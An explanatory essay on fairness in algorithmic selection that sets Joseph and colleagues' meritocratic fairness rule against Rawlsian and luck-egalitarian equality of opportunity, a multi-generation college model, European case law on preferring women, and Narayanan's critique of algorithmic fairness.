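Under the ideal of "careers open to talents", positions go to the best-qualified applicants, whoever their parents are. Khan and colleagues call this formal equality of opportunity and consider it moral progress over hereditary privilege. They show its limits with Bernard Williams's example of a warrior society. Any child may compete to become a warrior, and the best fighters win, but only the children of warriors get enough food and training to fight well. Even if the contests measure fighting ability perfectly and satisfy meritocratic fairness, most people would not call this society fair.

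John Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity goes further, requiring that people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it have the same prospects, whatever family they come from. The 2016 draft by Joseph and colleagues presents their rule as a mathematical version of this principle, but the two differ in the warrior society because Rawls compares people by their native talents, while the rule compares them by how well they would do now.

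The draft allows a separate function for each group, which helps people who are as well qualified as others but look worse on paper. A separate function would not help a child who is a weak fighter but could have become a strong one with enough food.

A defender of the rule can reply that Rawls's principle applies earlier in life, to schools and other institutions that shape what people become. Khan and colleagues observe that by the time somebody applies for a job, it is too late to give them the opportunities they missed. If a hospital appointed a weaker surgeon to make up for bad schools, its patients would receive worse care.

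Luck egalitarians go further than Rawls. Khan and colleagues attribute to Ronald Dworkin the view that the outcome of a fair competition should depend on people's responsible choices and not on luck, such as having rich parents. John Roemer's method of comparing effort among people in the same circumstances, described earlier, is one way to apply this view. In the warrior society, a hungry child who trained hard might then take a place from a well-fed child who would win any fight between them. Selecting the weaker fighter is a serious drawback if the warriors have to defend the society next month, but less of one for a military academy, which, like a college, exists partly to develop its students.

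Most jobs also give people training and experience that help them win the next job, so an early advantage grows. Khan and colleagues describe an investment bank that gives women smaller portfolios and slower promotions than men. When a senior post opens, the men are better qualified, and choosing one of them is fair by the formal standard. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson calls this "discrimination laundering", because the original discrimination now looks like a difference in qualifications. Measuring qualifications more accurately would not expose the discrimination, since the men really would do the job better.

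Sina Fazelpour and Zachary Lipton criticize research on fair algorithms for relying on ideals that assume a more just world. Lundgard (2020), in *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning*, explains the older debate behind this criticism. Ideal theorists work out principles for a society under favorable conditions, then use them as a guide. Non-ideal theorists start from existing injustices and ask what people can do about them now. In a society where everyone had had the same chance to develop, choosing the better qualified might be all that fairness required of an employer. But an employer in an unjust society does not necessarily make it more just by acting as if everyone had had that chance. Defenders of ideal theory can answer that we need an ideal to tell which departures from merit would be improvements, but they then concede that some might be.

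### Merit over many generations

Selection by merit can also lead to inequality between groups that start out exactly alike. Pokharel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies*, model a college that selects students in every generation and always knows who is qualified. They make these assumptions:

- There are two groups of the same size, and each person is either highly qualified or less qualified.
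- The college has places for a fixed share of the population, which is less than half. It takes highly qualified people first, and it takes people of each type at the same rate from both groups.
- A person who attends college becomes or remains highly qualified with a high probability p, whichever type he or she was before.
- A highly qualified person whom the college rejects stays highly qualified with a much lower probability q. A less qualified person whom it rejects stays less qualified.
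- The next generation starts with the types that result, and the process repeats.

They prove that this is the only deterministic way to fill every place while putting highly qualified people first and treating the two groups alike.

In this version of the model, the groups become equal on average. If the college has places for 30 percent of the population and p is 0.9, the long-run share of highly qualified people is 27 percent in each group. However, chance keeps creating gaps between small groups. With places for 10 percent of the population and about 100 people in each group, the long-run share is 9 percent in each group, but the largest gap over 100 generations averages around 10 percentage points.

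These gaps can last a long time even if they arose by accident, and they last longer the more reliably college makes people successful. With places for 30 percent, the model's equations imply that a small gap takes about five generations to halve if p is 0.9, and about 48 if p is 0.99.

In a second version, rejected members of the group that is ahead have a slightly higher chance than those of the other group of being highly qualified in the next round, for example because successful friends help them find work. Equality then no longer returns. If this advantage is three percentage points, q is zero and the college is the same as before, solving the equations gives long-run shares of 35 percent in the leading group and 20 percent in the other. If the advantage is 15 points or more, the trailing group ends up with no highly qualified members and no places at the college. The groups were identical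 at the start, so only chance decides which of them this happens to.

Pokharel and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simulation with continuous ability scores and 500 people in each group. Rejected members of the leading group received an average boost of 0.06, on a scale where the initial standard deviation was 1. After almost 500 generations, the leading group had about 60 percent of the places. Larger colleges reduced the imbalance but did not eliminate it.

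In large groups, the lasting gap arises only if the leading group helps its own rejected members, but selection by merit makes it much bigger. If the college admitted people by lottery, the same three-point advantage would produce shares of 29 and 27 percent instead of 35 and 20. The total number of highly qualified people would be practically the same, because the model assumes that college benefits less qualified students at least as much as highly qualified ones. That assumption rules out the efficiency argument for merit. If less qualified students succeeded less often at college, a lottery would produce fewer highly qualified people, and society would have to weigh that loss against the smaller gap.

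This assumption also changes what Joseph and colleagues' rule requires. If the college records whether a student is highly qualified after attending, every applicant has the same expected outcome, p. The rule then requires the college to give all applicants equal chances, so the policy labeled meritocratic in the model breaks it. That policy satisfies the rule only if the college records something that reflects how good its students already were, such as first-year grades.

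### Preferring a woman to an equally qualified man

Two European judgments show how a legal system has treated ties and near-ties. The European Court of Justice's *Marschall v Land Nordrhein-Westfalen* (1997) concerned a German teacher who had applied for promotion at a comprehensive school. He and a female candidate were equally qualified, according to their official assessments. The higher grade had fewer women than men, and the state's law gave women priority in such cases "unless reasons specific to an individual [male] candidate tilt the balance in his favour".

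In an earlier case, *Kalanke*, the court had held that automatic priority for equally qualified women was discrimination. It accepted the priority in *Marschall* on two conditions. The employer must assess each male candidate individually and choose him if something specific to him outweighs the women's priority, and the criteria used in that assessment must not discriminate against women.

The judges reasoned that equally qualified men and women do not necessarily have the same chances, because employers tend to promote the man on the basis of stereotypes, such as the belief that women will be absent more often. Priority for women can counteract this tendency. The argument is weaker when an algorithm breaks ties by lot, as the rule requires, because the lottery already gives both candidates the same chance. The remaining argument is that priority would help correct the shortage of women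 in higher grades. The French and British governments objected that this was equality of representation, which goes beyond equality of opportunity.

The European Court of Justice's *Abrahamsson and Anderson* (2000) concerned a professorship at the University of Göteborg. Under a Swedish program to increase the number of women professors, the university had to prefer a sufficiently qualified woman to a better-qualified man, unless the difference was so great that the appointment would no longer be objective. On scientific merit alone, the selection board voted five to three for Leif Anderson over a candidate named Destouni. After taking the program into account, it voted six to two for her, but she withdrew. The rector then appointed Elisabet Fogelqvist, whom the board had ranked behind Anderson. A Swedish appeals board found that Anderson was clearly stronger in science, that Fogelqvist was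 slightly stronger in administration, and that neither was clearly better at teaching.

The judges rejected the Swedish regulation because nobody could determine exactly how large a difference in qualifications was too large, so the choice among sufficiently qualified candidates ultimately depended on their sex. But the judges allowed a preference based on sex between candidates with "equivalent or substantially equivalent merits", provided that the employer assessed each person's situation objectively.

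The table compares these judgments with three versions of the rule. The 2016 draft by Joseph and colleagues formally restricts only pairs of unequal quality, so it has no requirement for ties. The version that protects only one group is the one-directional variant described earlier.

| Whom the employer prefers to a man | European judgments up to 2000 | The rule | The rule without its requirement for ties | The rule protecting only women |
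|---|---|---|---|---|
| An equally qualified woman, automatically | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| An equally qualified woman, after individual assessment | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| A woman with slightly lower but substantially equivalent merits, after individual assessment | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| A clearly less qualified woman | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |

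None of the three versions matches the judgments. The closest is the relaxation by Jabbari and colleagues, which forbids a selector from favoring a substantially worse candidate, because it lets the selector use other reasons when two candidates are close.

Better measurement sharpens the conflict between the rule and the court's standard. A man and a woman with the same official assessment for a teaching job probably differ a little in how well they would do it. If an algorithm could detect that the man was better by one part in a thousand, European judges might still regard the two as substantially equivalent, but the rule would forbid the school to give the woman the higher chance. As measurement becomes more precise, the rule leaves fewer ties and near-ties to decide by lot, while the court's standard still lets the selector consider other reasons.

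### Fair algorithms and fair institutions

These arguments treat fairness as something a selection algorithm can have or lack, which Narayanan (2025) questions in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* A claim that an algorithm is fair has little connection with what happens to people if it describes only the algorithm's statistical properties. If it describes the whole decision process, including the organization, the people who use the algorithm and the society around them, nobody can establish it by studying the algorithm alone.

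He uses hiring software as an example. Vendors advertise that their products have passed audits for bias, but he knows of no vendor that has let outsiders test whether its product predicts job performance. When journalists tested a tool that scores video interviews, the same video got a much higher score after they digitally added a bookshelf or a pair of glasses. Employers use such tools mostly for retail and call center jobs, and rarely to hire the psychologists and engineers who build them. An audit that compares applicants for one job cannot detect this difference between jobs.

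The effects of an algorithm also depend on how people respond to it. After Kentucky introduced risk scores for defendants awaiting trial, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants. This was because judges in mostly white rural counties became more lenient than judges in mixed urban ones, not because the scores were more racially biased than judges' own decisions. Within each county, release increased by similar amounts for both groups.

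Narayanan proposes studying "algorithmic bureaucracies", which include the people who set the goals, handle appeals and make exceptions. Some important choices lie outside the selection problem. An agency with a fixed budget might do more good by helping more people than by predicting more accurately who needs help most. Goals are also hard to specify in advance. He cites Charles Lindblom's 1959 argument that officials learn how much they value one goal relative to another only by comparing actual policies. The shoe store's owner would have the same problem if she had to decide, before hiring anyone, how many sales she would give up to avoid rewarding prejudice. Narayanan thinks that disputes about how far to correct past injustice belong in democratic politics, and that no fairness definition can resolve them.

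Narayanan's argument is a sound warning against taking one test as proof of fairness. An employer could satisfy meritocratic fairness in every round while advertising its jobs only in wealthy neighborhoods and giving rejected applicants no way to correct mistakes in their files. But this does not make such tests useless. In *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi also warn against treating a satisfied fairness criterion as proof of justice. They point out that every real system departs from the ideal distribution, and they think fairness criteria should check whether these departures harm some groups more than others. In their textbook, Narayanan, Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt similarly treat fairness metrics as diagnostics but reject them as constraints.

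Meritocratic fairness is a constraint, so it needs a different defense. One defense is that it limits the chances an employer may give to particular people, rather than the statistical properties of a score. If a company lets FairBandits make the final choice, the algorithm's lottery is the company's decision. An applicant who had a lower chance than a less qualified rival could then complain about the company, and better advertising or a better appeals process would not answer the complaint unless it changed the decision. This defense fails if the algorithm only draws up a shortlist for recruiters to choose from. Each applicant's chance then depends on both the shortlist and the recruiters, and even a perfectly fair shortlist cannot guarantee that a better applicant is at least as likely to get the job as a worse one.
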